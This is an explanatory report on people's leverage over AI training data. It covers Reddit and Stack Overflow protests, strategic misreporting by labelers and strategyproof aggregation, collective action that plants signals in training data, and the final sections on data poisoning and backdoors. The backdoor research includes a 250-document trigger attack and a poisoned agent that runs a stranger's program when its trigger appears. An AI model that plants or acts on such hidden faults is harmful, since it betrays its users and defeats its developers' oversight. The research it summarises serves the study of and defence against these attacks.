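The experiment with opted-out websites suggests that some of these groups would have more leverage than others. Other sources can't fully replace the material that medical publishers have. News publishers would have to do more than block AI companies from their own sites, because much of what they publish reappears on other sites.

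### Protests against real companies

In January 2021, millions of people deleted their WhatsApp accounts after Facebook, its owner, announced that it would share WhatsApp data with the rest of the company. Many moved to Signal or Telegram, and Facebook delayed the change. MIT Technology Review gives this as a possible example of data leverage. But WhatsApp was losing customers as well as data, and its competitors were free and easy to join, so Facebook may have been responding only to the loss of customers.

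Reddit's users had less success. In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would charge for its API, which outside programs use to read its posts. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that Reddit's data was "really valuable" and that the company didn't need to give all that value to the largest companies for free, according to Platformer's *Reddit goes dark*. The new prices also applied to independent apps that people used to read Reddit. The developer of one, Apollo, calculated that he would have to pay $20 million a year and decided to shut it down.

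In June 2023, volunteer moderators closed more than 8,000 of Reddit's discussion forums for 48 hours. Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023) reported that people were worried about losing moderation tools and apps for disabled users. Engadget's *Reddit's average daily traffic fell during blackout, according to third-party data* described a small but noticeable drop in visits. At the height of the protest, people spent about 16% less time on Reddit than usual, according to Android Authority's *Data suggests Reddit protests negatively affected traffic, advertiser engagement* (2023). Reddit said the effect on its revenue wasn't significant.

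The company introduced the charges anyway. More than 1,800 forums were still closed that August, but the moderators of one popular forum, r/aww, told their members that the protest had failed, according to Slashdot's *Are the Reddit Protests Over?*. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) followed people who had used the independent apps. After the apps shut down, 22% of them left Reddit, but the group's comments fell by only 16%, which suggests that those who left had commented less than average. About 45% of the people who had publicly threatened to leave did so. The study found no effect on activity across Reddit as a whole. The company had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025, and in September 2026 it announced that it would close its public API altogether.

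The blackout was mainly a boycott. The protesters wanted outside apps to keep their access to Reddit's posts, and few seem to have been trying to keep those posts from AI developers. Closing a forum stopped new discussion and hid the old posts from visitors, but Reddit still had them. The protest is therefore little evidence of how much a longer strike would have harmed an AI model.

The 2024 protest at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, came closer to a data strike. That May, the company announced an agreement to supply its content to OpenAI. Some users deleted their answers or replaced them with protest messages. Moderators restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts, and the agreement went ahead. Because the site kept the existing answers, the protesters could withhold only new ones.

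## What can one person gain by reporting falsely to a learning system?

If a developer averages everyone's reports, one person can pull the model towards the result she wants by reporting falsely. Other methods, such as taking the median, can make honesty her best choice, with some loss of accuracy. These methods work only for people who want the model's output to match their own views, so someone who wants the model to fail still has a reason to lie.

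### Changing a record to win a decision

The best-known theory of this kind concerns the people a model judges, not the people who train it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game with two players. The rule-maker first publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Each person then sees the rule and may spend money or effort changing her data to get accepted. The rule-maker wants to accept those who deserved it on their original data.

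Their example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do better at school, so a school might use the number of books to choose its pupils. Suppose it wants children whose homes have at least 100 books, and every family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. If the school asks for 100 books, families with 60 to 99 buy the rest and get in. If it asks for 140, families with 100 to 139 buy the rest, but a family with 99 would need 41 more and doesn't buy them, so the school admits exactly the children it wanted.

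The higher bar makes a family with 100 books buy 40 more to prove what was already true. It also works only if all families are willing to spend about the same amount. If a rich family would buy 80 books and a poor one only 20, a rich child whose family started with 60 books gets in, while a poor child whose family started with 100 doesn't.

Hardt and colleagues devised a method that learns the right shift from past examples if the cost of a change has a simple form, as with books. They tested it on 7,076 user comments from Apontador, a Brazilian review site, half of them spam. In their simulation, spammers could cheaply add words but lost revenue if they removed a web address. The method beat a standard spam filter even when spammers changed their messages only a little and the researchers had misjudged the costs. With more complicated costs, finding a good rule can take an impractical amount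 of computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a rule that no small change would improve can take an impractical amount.

If the school trains next year's rule on this year's families, its data will include book collections that families enlarged in response to its own rule. This is an example of performative prediction, in which a model changes the data it later learns from. *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits Perdomo and colleagues with founding the field in 2020. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of an app that recommends the fastest route, which then becomes congested because so many drivers take it. Researchers look for predictions that remain correct after people act on them, a condition that *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) describes as a fixed point. The app's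 prediction of a 30-minute drive is stable if the drive takes 30 minutes with the drivers it attracts.

When one of the families changes its own record to win a decision, the rule stays as it was. A labeler changes the examples from which the developer builds the rule, so her false report can affect everyone who later uses the model. *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2018) sorts research on the subject partly by what people can alter. The families alter features, the facts a model receives about a case, while labelers alter labels, the answers it learns to give.

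### Raters who care about the result

Some labelers have a stake in what the model learns. In an example from Dekel, Fischer and Procaccia's *Incentive compatible regression learning* (2010), a search company pays people to score web pages. For the query "jaguar", an animal lover might give the carmaker's site an unfairly low score so that pages about the animal rise in the results.

They also describe a real case at the fashion chain Zara, which forecast demand partly from its store managers' requests. The managers' pay depended largely on their own stores' sales, and they often asked for more stock than they needed when they expected a popular item to run short.

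Suppose five raters score a new customer-service model out of 10. Their honest scores are 6, 6, 7, 7 and 8, and each wants the final score to be as close as possible to her own. One of the raters whose honest score is 6 reports 1 instead.

| How the developer combines the scores | All honest | One rater reports 1 instead of 6 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mean | 6.8 | 5.8 |
| Median | 7 | 7 |

With the mean, her lie brings the final score within 0.2 of her own view, which is 6, while an honest report would have left it 0.8 away. Reporting 2 would make it exactly 6. With the median, she can't change the final score, because the other four scores are 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the middle score is 7 whatever she reports.

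The rater whose true rating is 8 can move the median by reporting falsely, but only further from 8. The median is 7 if she reports honestly, 6.5 if she reports 6.5, and 6 if she reports 6 or less.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a result she prefers by reporting falsely, whatever the others report. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares such a method to a menu. The other people's reports determine which results are on a person's menu, and if she reports honestly, she gets the one she likes best. The menu for the rater who holds 8 runs from 6 to 7, so she gets 7 by reporting honestly.

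The same difference appears when a developer fits a model to many different cases. The mean is the number with the smallest total squared error, and the median has the smallest total absolute error. Dekel and colleagues proved that fitting a model by absolute error is strategyproof if each person supplies one label and cares only about the model's answer for the case they labeled. Even people who coordinate their reports can't all gain. Fitting by squared error, the more common choice, isn't strategyproof.

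The protection can fail when each person supplies several labels. Suppose two labelers each judge three of a model's answers, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, and the developer gives the model one overall score, which is the more common label, or 0 if there is a tie. The first labeler's honest judgements are 1, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 0 and 1. The labels tie, so the score is 0, which matches one of the first labeler's judgements. If she reports 1, 1 and 1 instead, the score becomes 1, which matches two of her honest judgements.

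Dekel and colleagues solve this by finding the single score that best fits each labeler's judgements and replacing all her labels with it before combining everyone's labels. The first labeler now counts as 1, 1 and 1 even if she is honest, so she has no reason to lie. But the total error can be up to three times the smallest possible, and they proved that no strategyproof method can guarantee better without paying people. Their solution also isn't strategyproof for a model as simple as a straight line with an adjustable slope and height.

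Some evidence suggests that people respond to these incentives. Huang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression*, cite a laboratory study by Perote and others in which people misreported more when researchers fitted a line by minimizing squared error than when the researchers used a strategyproof method.

### What honesty costs in accuracy

Developers usually want a small squared error, which penalises large mistakes heavily, but a strategyproof method may not achieve the smallest one. For the five honest raters, the total squared error is 2.8 around the mean and 3 around the median, which is only 7% more. If three raters instead gave 0 and two gave 10, the mean would be 4 and the median 0. The total squared error would be 120 around the mean and 200 around the median, which is 67% more. The median's error approaches twice the mean's when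 a large group splits almost evenly between two extremes.

Huang and colleagues worked out the worst case for linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by adding up weighted features. Each person reports one label, and the developer already knows the features. The best strategyproof method can have a squared error up to d + 1 times the minimum, where d is the number of weights the model learns. A model that values homes from ten features plus a constant learns 11 weights, so its error could be up to 12 times the minimum. A model that learns only a single overall score has d = 1, which gives the factor of 2.

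This improves on earlier guarantees, which weakened as more people reported. But it would be useless for a model with millions of weights, and a language model isn't a linear regression.

A lottery can sometimes reduce the extra error. The developer picks some people at random, fits their reports exactly, and then fits everyone else's as closely as that allows. A person in the chosen group can't improve on an exact fit, and anyone outside it has limited influence. If people mind errors in proportion to their size, this keeps the average squared error below twice the minimum, and for the model of home values the factor falls from 12 to about 1.86. But if people mind errors in proportion to their square, no lottery improves on 12. The developer would therefore have to know quite precisely how much people dislike errors of different sizes.

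### Labelers who train a language model

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied this theory to preference comparisons. They showed that labelers can gain by lying under two existing methods for learning from people who disagree. One method estimates how much each labeler values each possible answer, then trains the model to give the answer with the highest total value.

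An example from their proof shows how a labeler can exploit this. Suppose one labeler cares only about accuracy and another only about courtesy. Style A scores 0.5 for each quality, while style B scores 0.75 for accuracy and 0 for courtesy.

| Value the developer estimates | Style A | Style B |
|---|---:|---:|
| First labeler, if honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second labeler, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
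| First labeler, if she pretends to dislike courtesy | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total after her false report | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first labeler switches the model to style B by pretending to dislike courtesy. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second labeler gets nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also proved that a single strategic labeler can make the model almost worthless to everyone else, no matter how many others there are. In their example, the others' preferences are individually weak, so one very strong false preference outweighs them all. A developer may therefore avoid the worst of this harm by limiting how strongly any one labeler's preferences count.

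Making the method strategyproof can also reduce the total value it achieves. With k labelers, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, and the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. Other answers are worth almost nothing. Picking the shared second choice would give a total value of 9.9. But under the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, a rule able to pick any of three or more options is strategyproof only if it always follows the same voter. Following one labeler gives a total of about 1, even if that labeler is chosen by lottery.

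Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that the developer can adjust each quality of the answers separately, for example by making them more courteous without making them less accurate. They estimate how much each labeler values each quality, take the median for each quality, and choose the model that does best under the least favourable values consistent with the data. A labeler can still gain a little by lying because the estimates contain errors, but the limit on her gain halves whenever the number of comparisons she supplies quadruples.

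Adding labelers brings the median closer to the average, but it also means combining more estimates, each of them uncertain. Under the guarantee that Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, doubling the number of labelers means each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the estimation error under the same limit. The developer also has to track who made each comparison.

Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the standard training method, which pools everyone's comparisons, can be close to strategyproof. Suppose an honest labeler always picks the answer she likes better, and the finished model gives each answer as often as labelers picked it. A false comparison then only makes the model give her preferred answer less often. She can't exaggerate, because a comparison records only which answer she picked, not how much she prefers it.

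Real labelers don't always pick the answer they prefer. In the usual reward model, someone with a mild preference might pick her preferred answer 60% of the time. If she picks it every time, she makes a mild preference look like a strong one. Reinforcement learning also pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answers instead of matching how often labelers chose each one, which probably gives people more reason to lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that learning from pooled comparisons can resemble the Borda count, a voting system in which an option earns points for each rival that a voter ranks below it. A voter can help her favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

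Copying labelers' proportions can also serve people badly when a few care deeply about something and most have a weak preference the other way. In theory, the result can be worse than the best compromise by any amount, but Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers.

### When someone wants the model to fail

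These results assume that each person wants the model to give the answers she prefers. The contractor who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst answers wanted the opposite, so most of the guarantees don't apply to someone like that.

| Result | Does it hold for someone who wants a bad model? |
|---|---|
| Honesty is her best choice | No |
| She gains nothing by staying out | No |
| The error stays within a known multiple of the minimum | No, because the proof assumes honest reports |
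| Other people's reports limit how far she can move a median | Yes |

Suppose the company will release the customer-service model only if its final score is at least 6.5, and one of the five raters wants to stop the release. If the company uses the mean, any rater can do so by reporting 1. If it uses the median, a rater whose honest score is 7 or 8 can stop the release, because reporting 1 instead lowers the median to 6. The two raters whose honest score is 6 can't, so only those who think more highly of the model are able to sabotage it. No single rater can push the median below 6.

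Not every strategyproof method limits the damage in this way. A rule that always follows one labeler is strategyproof, but that labeler could ruin the model alone. If the model copies the choices of 1,000 equally weighted labelers in proportion, one saboteur controls only 0.1% of its choices. Huang and colleagues point out that a rule that ignores every report is also strategyproof. Saboteurs couldn't affect the model under that rule, but it would learn nothing from honest labelers either.

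The median protects a developer only when enough other people label the same thing. If only one specialist at a bank can judge answers about closing a dead customer's account, the median is whatever she reports.

Someone who wants the model never to exist may not care what answers it gives. In Dekel and colleagues' setting, a rater gains nothing by refusing to report, because the developer fits the model to everyone else's reports, and the result may suit her less. But the worker in *Labor as Capital* earns less as the AI improves, so she may gain by withholding data even if she doesn't want to change the AI's answers.

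Dekel and colleagues set out to discourage false data rather than build methods that tolerate it. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise distinguish their work from research that assumes some comparisons are false and tries to learn from the rest. A developer who faces a saboteur needs methods that tolerate false data. Strategyproofness also doesn't help much with a labeler who clicks at random to finish sooner. She doesn't care what the model learns, so the promise of a result closer to her view gives her no reason to be more careful.

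## How large must a group be to steer a model by changing its data?

A group that supplies less than 1% of a model's training data can sometimes determine how the model responds to a rare kind of input, because the data contains few competing examples. Changing how the model responds to common inputs takes a far larger share. The evidence comes from theory and from experiments in which researchers altered the data themselves. Real groups have tried similar things, but there seems to be no public measurement of their effect on a company's model.

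### Planting and erasing a signal

When a model learns from thousands of people, one person's data rarely makes a difference. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out what a group can achieve through algorithmic collective action, in which members coordinate changes to their own data to steer what a model learns. Unlike data strikers, the members keep supplying data, and they usually want the model to work, but in their favour.

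Suppose freelancers upload their résumés to a job site, which trains a model to tag each résumé with the person's skills. A share α of the résumés comes from members of a group, who all alter theirs according to one plan. The site trains on the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P* is the group's altered data and P₀ is ordinary data. The theory assumes that members are a random cross-section of the site's users, so their résumés looked like everyone else's before they changed anything.

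The group may want to plant a signal by teaching the model to link a feature to a chosen answer. For example, members might add an unusual formatting mark to their résumés so that the model learns to tag any résumé containing the mark as a web developer's. The group's success, S(α), is the share of new résumés that would get this tag if someone added the mark to them. The critical mass is the smallest group that can reach a given level of success.

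The group may also want to erase a signal, so that the model ignores information such as a freelancer's gender. Success is then the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer with and without that information. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) adds a third aim, "unplanting", which is to stop the model from linking a signal to a particular answer.

### Why a small group can win

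For example, a site might have 100,000 résumés, 1,000 of them from the group. All the members add the mark and tag themselves as web developers. Of the other 99,000 résumés, 99, or one in a thousand, happen to have the same mark. In the worst case for the group, all 99 belong to people who share one other skill, such as database administration.

An ideal classifier gives each type of input the answer that most often goes with it in the training data. If the model used only the mark, it would give the group's answer, because the group's résumés outnumber the ordinary ones by 1,000 to 99. But the model can also distinguish résumés by other features, such as the person's experience, so the group's must outnumber the ordinary ones within each type of marked résumé. At worst, all 99 ordinary résumés are of a type that includes only 99 of the group's, and the group's don't outnumber them there.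 The model still gives the group's answer for the group's other 901 résumés. Because members are a cross-section of users, it will also give that answer for at least 90.1% of new résumés with the mark.

The general formula for an ideal classifier is

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ.

The fraction (1 − α)/α is the number of ordinary examples for each altered one, here 99. ξ is the share of ordinary examples that carry the signal, here 0.001. Δ is the largest lead any rival answer has over the group's answer among those examples. In the worst case Δ is 1, and the guarantee is 1 − 99 × 1 × 0.001 = 0.901, or about 90%. If 60% of those examples had the rival answer and 40% already had the group's, Δ would be 0.2 and the guarantee would rise to 98%.

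The next table solves the formula for the share of the data that guarantees 90% success. A smaller group might also succeed, because the formula assumes the worst case for where the ordinary examples fall.

| Ordinary examples that carry the signal | Group needed if Δ = 1 | Group needed if Δ = 0.2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10 | 50% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.1% | 2.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.02% |

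Real models aren't ideal classifiers, and the guarantee weakens as they make more errors. Hardt and colleagues corrected this part of the formula in a 2024 revision of their paper, but the formula for the ideal case didn't change.

The group also has less power if its members can't change the answers attached to their data. For example, a freelancer may be able to reformat her résumé but not choose which skills the site lists. Then only members who already have the desired tag can help, by adding the mark to their résumés. The guarantee becomes 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) × ξ, where p is the lowest probability of the desired answer for any kind of ordinary input. With α at 1% and ξ at 0.1%, the guarantee is 90% if p is 0.5, but only 10% if p is 0.1. A paid labeler has more power than the freelancer because her job is to supply the answers.

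The size of the group needed to erase a signal depends on how much the signal matters. Suppose that knowing a freelancer's gender changes the probability of a tag by up to 1 percentage point, averaged over all freelancers. A group then needs about 17% of the data to be sure of 90% success. If the average change is 0.1 percentage points, it needs about 2%. Each member has to report the tag that would be most likely if nobody knew her gender. No freelancer could work this out alone, but the group can estimate it by pooling its members' data.

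### Fewer than 125 résumés

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing site. They used 25,000 to train a small language model to recognise ten IT skills, and kept the rest for testing. Over more than 2,000 training runs, they varied how many résumés they altered and how they altered them.

A group that added an unusual mark to résumés and also changed their tags could control the model's answer with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. In a talk on the same work, Mendler-Dünner, Hardt and colleagues put the figure at about 0.1%, or roughly 25 résumés.

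When the researchers left the tags alone, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired tag. That was about 1% of all the training data when the desired tag was database administrator, 2% for web developer and 5% for software developer, the most common of the three. Even then, they could get the model to include the desired tag among its predictions but couldn't reliably make it the top one. The theory suggests this is because the rest of a résumé often points strongly to some other tag. The researchers tested this by giving random tags to a small part of the data, which weakened those other clues, and control over the top prediction improved dramatically.

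They also found that a group had more influence on a model that had trained for longer. The extra training made the model better at its task and at picking up the planted signal, so a developer can't assume that a good model will be hard to steer.

### A song in the right place

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, simulated a group of fans who want a streaming service to recommend a new song. The researchers trained a recommender released by the music service Deezer, using 980,000 playlists made by Spotify users. Each fan added the song to one playlist and changed nothing else.

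The researchers measured amplification, the share of other people's playlists for which the model recommended the song, divided by the share of playlists that the fans had changed. An amplification of 1 means the model recommended the song only in proportion to the share of playlists changed. The table compares fans who put the song in random positions with fans who agreed on a rule for placing it, based on how common the neighbouring songs were. The last column shows amplification multiplied by the size of the group.

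| Share of playlists changed | Amplification, random position | Amplification, agreed rule | Playlists for which the song was recommended, agreed rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02% | 0 | 23 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 3.4 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 0.2% | 4.3 | 11 | 2.1% |

When fans shared a goal but no method, the smallest group had no effect. When they followed a rule, as few as 60 playlists could give an amplification of up to 25, about 40 times that of an average song equally common in the training data. The absolute effect was still small. A group with 0.02% of the playlists got its song recommended for about one playlist in 200, which might matter a lot to an unknown singer but hardly at all to the streaming service.

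Other listeners were barely affected either. When the group held more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the song's recommendations replaced a song that the listener would have wanted. The fans needed some information about how popular other songs were, but a group with 1% of the playlists got over 85% of the full effect by using public stream counts.

### Who gains by joining?

A group has to recruit members before it can reach critical mass, and people may prefer to let others do the work. Hardt and colleagues give a simple condition. Suppose that full success is worth 1 to each person, that joining costs c, and that people who stay out still get a fraction γ of the benefit. Joining pays only if

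S(α) − c > γ × S(α), or S(α) > c/(1 − γ).

Suppose the burden of joining equals 30% of the benefit of complete success, and outsiders get half the benefit that members get. Joining is then worthwhile once the success rate passes 60%. In the job site example, 0.25% of the data is enough to guarantee that rate. Once the group reaches that size, everyone has a reason to join, but the first members lose out until then, so somebody may have to pay them. The freelancers can also keep the mark secret, which leaves outsiders with no benefit.

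Delivery drivers can't keep the benefit to themselves as easily. In 2019, two drivers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery service in the US, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed that when a driver turned down an order, the app offered it to another driver for slightly more money. They asked other drivers to refuse every order that paid less than $7.

*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign mathematically. In the model, the app offers each order to an idle driver chosen at random and adds 25 cents after each refusal. Members refuse anything below $7, while other drivers accept any price. An order that starts at $4 reaches $7 after 12 refusals, so a member gets it only if the app picks members 13 times in a row. The chance of this is about 1 in 8,000 if half of the idle drivers are members, and about 1 in 4 if nine in ten are.

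Non-members take the remaining orders, often at prices that members' refusals have raised. When there are more orders than drivers can deliver, non-members are soon busy, so members get $7 for each order left and earn more than non-members. When there are too many drivers for the orders available, a driver can earn more by staying out of the campaign and accepting the higher prices. The average driver gains in both cases. Sigg and colleagues suggest that drivers organise in shifts, so that fewer compete at once.

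The drivers were responding to what they thought was a fixed pricing rule, not trying to change what a model learned. A fixed rule has no rare cases in which a few examples can outweigh the rest, which helps explain why the drivers needed far more members than the freelancers did.

### What weakens a group

Members' mistakes can make a group less effective. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with groups in which up to half of the members misunderstood the instructions. When those members used the wrong mark and a random tag, the success rate of a group with 0.5% of the data fell from nearly 100% to below 60%. The rate was much higher for a group of that size when they got only the mark wrong.

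A group with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate outperformed one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate, even though the larger group contributed more data that followed the plan correctly (0.30% of the total, compared with 0.225%). The mistakes therefore seem to have worked against the plan as well as wasting effort. An organiser may do better by training existing members than by doubling their number.

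Other groups can also interfere. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) describes a city that uses a model to choose climate measures for each neighbourhood, partly from residents' posts on a forum. Suppose one residents' group wants rain gardens, another wants street trees, and each supplies 1% of the data. If a tenth of the second group's posts carry the first group's signal, the first group's guarantee falls from 90% to about 80%. If the second group is five times as large, the guarantee falls to about 41%. The overlap does no harm if both groups want the same thing.

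Two groups may interfere with each other even if they choose different marks. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), Karan and colleagues describe an experiment where groups with different marks and different aims both did worse, perhaps because the model treated the marks as similar. A group usually doesn't know what others are planning, but *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how it can still calculate a guarantee from its own data, either by assuming the worst about the others or by using whatever it knows about them. The researchers checked these guarantees on models trained with artificial data and US census data.

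Ben-Dov and colleagues (2024) found in *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* that a group's effective size also depends heavily on the company's choice of learning method. One method they studied is designed to improve results for whichever part of the population the model serves worst. If a method like this gave altered examples five times the usual weight, a group with 1% of the data would count as nearly 5%. A method that gave them less weight would reduce the group's effective size.

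Privacy protection can make a group weaker even if the company doesn't intend it to. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2025) studied private training, which limits what a model can reveal about any one person. A model learns in small steps, and each example pulls its settings in some direction. Private training caps the pull of each example and adds random noise. To redirect the model completely, a group with 1% of the data must cancel the pull of the other 99%, so its examples must pull 99 times as hard as the average pull of the rest, and a cap can make that impossible. In experiments on several datasets, private training reduced groups' success, although a group could still succeed under fairly strict privacy settings. The noise also makes the model less useful.

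Finally, the company may not train on the altered data. Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026) point out in *Test-Time Collective Action* that users rarely control whether a company retrains its model. The company can use data it collected before the group began, or wait for a model that resists the changes. It can also clean the data. A signal works best when it is rare in ordinary data, but a company can look for a rare mark that suddenly appears in a thousand résumés. A site that strips out unusual formatting before training would remove the mark without having to detect it.

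### Can workers use this to slow a replacement?

Most of this theory is about steering a model towards a particular answer. A worker who fears that an AI will take her job may instead want to make it worse at everything, which is harder by the same arithmetic.

Suppose a company has 100,000 recordings of calls about double charges, and its agents normally refund the customer. If 1% of the agents refuse the refund on purpose, the ordinary recordings outnumber theirs by 99 to 1. An ideal classifier would still refund every customer, but a model that copied the agents' choices in proportion would refuse about one in a hundred. The group has no rare signal to exploit here, because all the agents handle calls like these.

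Hardt and colleagues also studied groups that try to move a whole model to a target state, using simple models for which training has a single best solution. The worse the target fits ordinary data, the harder that data pulls the model back, and the larger the group must be. If ordinary data pulls with a strength of 1 and altered data can pull toward the target with a strength of 9, the group needs 10% of the data. If ordinary data pulls with a strength of 3 because the target fits it worse, the group needs 25%. Large language models are far more complicated, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the effect.

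Planting a signal is easier, but the fault it causes appears only when the signal is present. An automated call-centre agent with a planted fault could handle nearly all its calls well, so the company would still have a reason to replace its staff. In the playlist study, Baumann and Mendler-Dünner saw it as an advantage that promoting the fans' song did so little harm to the recommender.

Small groups have more power over tasks that only they perform. Suppose a bank has ten specialists who handle calls about customers who have died. If all ten recorded the same wrong procedure, a model would have no correct examples to learn from. But the bank would know whose recordings to check, which a job site with thousands of anonymous freelancers might not.

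The condition for joining is also harder to meet. If a group of accountants delays an AI that would replace them, every accountant at the firm keeps her job for longer, including those who took no part. Suppose the expected harm from joining, perhaps from the risk of dismissal, equals 30% of the benefit of success, and outsiders get 80% of that benefit. An accountant would then gain by joining only if the chance of success were above 150%, which is impossible. The accountants would need some other reason to take part, such as loyalty to one another or anger at the firm.

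Steering better suits workers who want fairer treatment from a model that ranks them, sets their pay or controls who sees their work. They want the model to keep working, and a small change in its behaviour may be enough.

### Has any real group done it?

People have often acted together against the software that manages them. Sigg and colleagues collected 30 examples, including Uber drivers who logged off at the same time to push up fares, and Amazon delivery drivers who hung phones in trees to be first in line for nearby orders. Most of these people were exploiting a system that was already running, and their actions didn't depend on what a model learned later.

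A few cases come closer. One singer asked fans to play a song repeatedly and add it to playlists to raise it in Spotify's rankings. Fan fiction writers in the US published irreverent stories to confuse the services that collect text for AI. Crowd Dynamics Lab's *Algorithmic Collective Action With Two Collectives* (2025) mentions Taylor Swift fans who organised to promote new versions of her songs, and artists who add watermarks to protect their work from AI.

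These examples show that people will coordinate what they supply, but not that a model learned what the group wanted. A song can climb a chart because the service counts plays, with no training involved, and a few odd stories among billions of pages may have no noticeable effect on a model. Measuring the effect would require comparing models trained with and without the group's data, which usually only the company can do. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner looked for signs of coordinated placement in their million Spotify playlists, which users made between 2010 and 2017. No song came close to the advantage that their imaginary fans achieved, which suggests that nobody was using such a method at the time.

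## How little poisoned data does it take to damage a large model?

In experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a narrow fault in a language model, however much ordinary text it had trained on. Making a model worse at everything takes far more bad data. Later stages of training often remove a planted fault. There seems to be no public evidence that a protest has damaged the training of any model in commercial use.

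### A worse model or a hidden fault

Bad data that lowers a model's general quality has to compete with all the good data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared language models that differed only in whether a share ε of their pretraining text was corrupted. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text, and found that its relative increase roughly followed

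Δ = C × ε^a,

where C and a varied with the model's size and how long it had trained.

In simple theories, the exponent a is 2, so doubling the amount of bad data quadruples the harm. A fully trained model is like a ball at the bottom of a valley, where a small push sideways hardly changes its height, so a little bad data does very little harm. Halder and colleagues proved that this holds whenever the training objective changes smoothly with the share of poison. Their own models gave values of a that weren't whole numbers. They suggest this happens because rare examples carry much of the information in language, and a model that learns a lot from rare examples is also influenced more by bad ones.

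The table shows why a matters, using illustrative values of a and an assumed 10% rise in perplexity when a tenth of the data is bad.

| Share of bad data | Rise in perplexity if a = 0.5 | Rise if a = 1 | Rise if a = 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1% | 3.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.00016% | 0.04% | 0.00016% | practically 0 |

The last row uses the share of training data that 250 documents made up for the largest model in the experiment described below. At that share, nobody would notice the loss of general quality, even in the column where small amounts of poison do the most harm.

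Random errors in preference comparisons also have to be common before they do much damage. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on comparisons in which researchers had randomly swapped some of the labels for the better and worse answers. Swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers for one model, while a larger model required 33%. When the researchers swapped half the labels, which leaves no information about quality, the reward model tended to give longer answers higher scores.

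### The 250-document experiment

A backdoor is a planted fault that stays hidden until a particular phrase or situation, called a trigger, sets it off. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied a simple backdoor that made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

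Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model's training text contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

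If an attack's success had depended on the percentage of poisoned data, a 13-billion-parameter model would have needed about 5,400 poisoned documents to match the share that worked in a 600-million-parameter model. Earlier research often assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data, which for the largest models would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data because the trigger, like the freelancers' formatting mark, almost never appears in ordinary text. Another billion clean pages would give the model few, if any, examples of a different response to it. The model still needs enough poisoned examples to learn to link the trigger with the response, which would explain why 100 documents failed. Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text.

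Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. When they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the number of poisoned examples still largely determined whether the model learned the fault.

Anthropic describes the planted behaviour as low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful faults. The researchers didn't test whether the gibberish fault would survive the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a different fault.

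### Does a fault from pretraining survive?

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous fault. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then used only clean data for fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the models into agents that type commands on a user's computer. When the trigger appeared, a poisoned agent might download and run a stranger's program.

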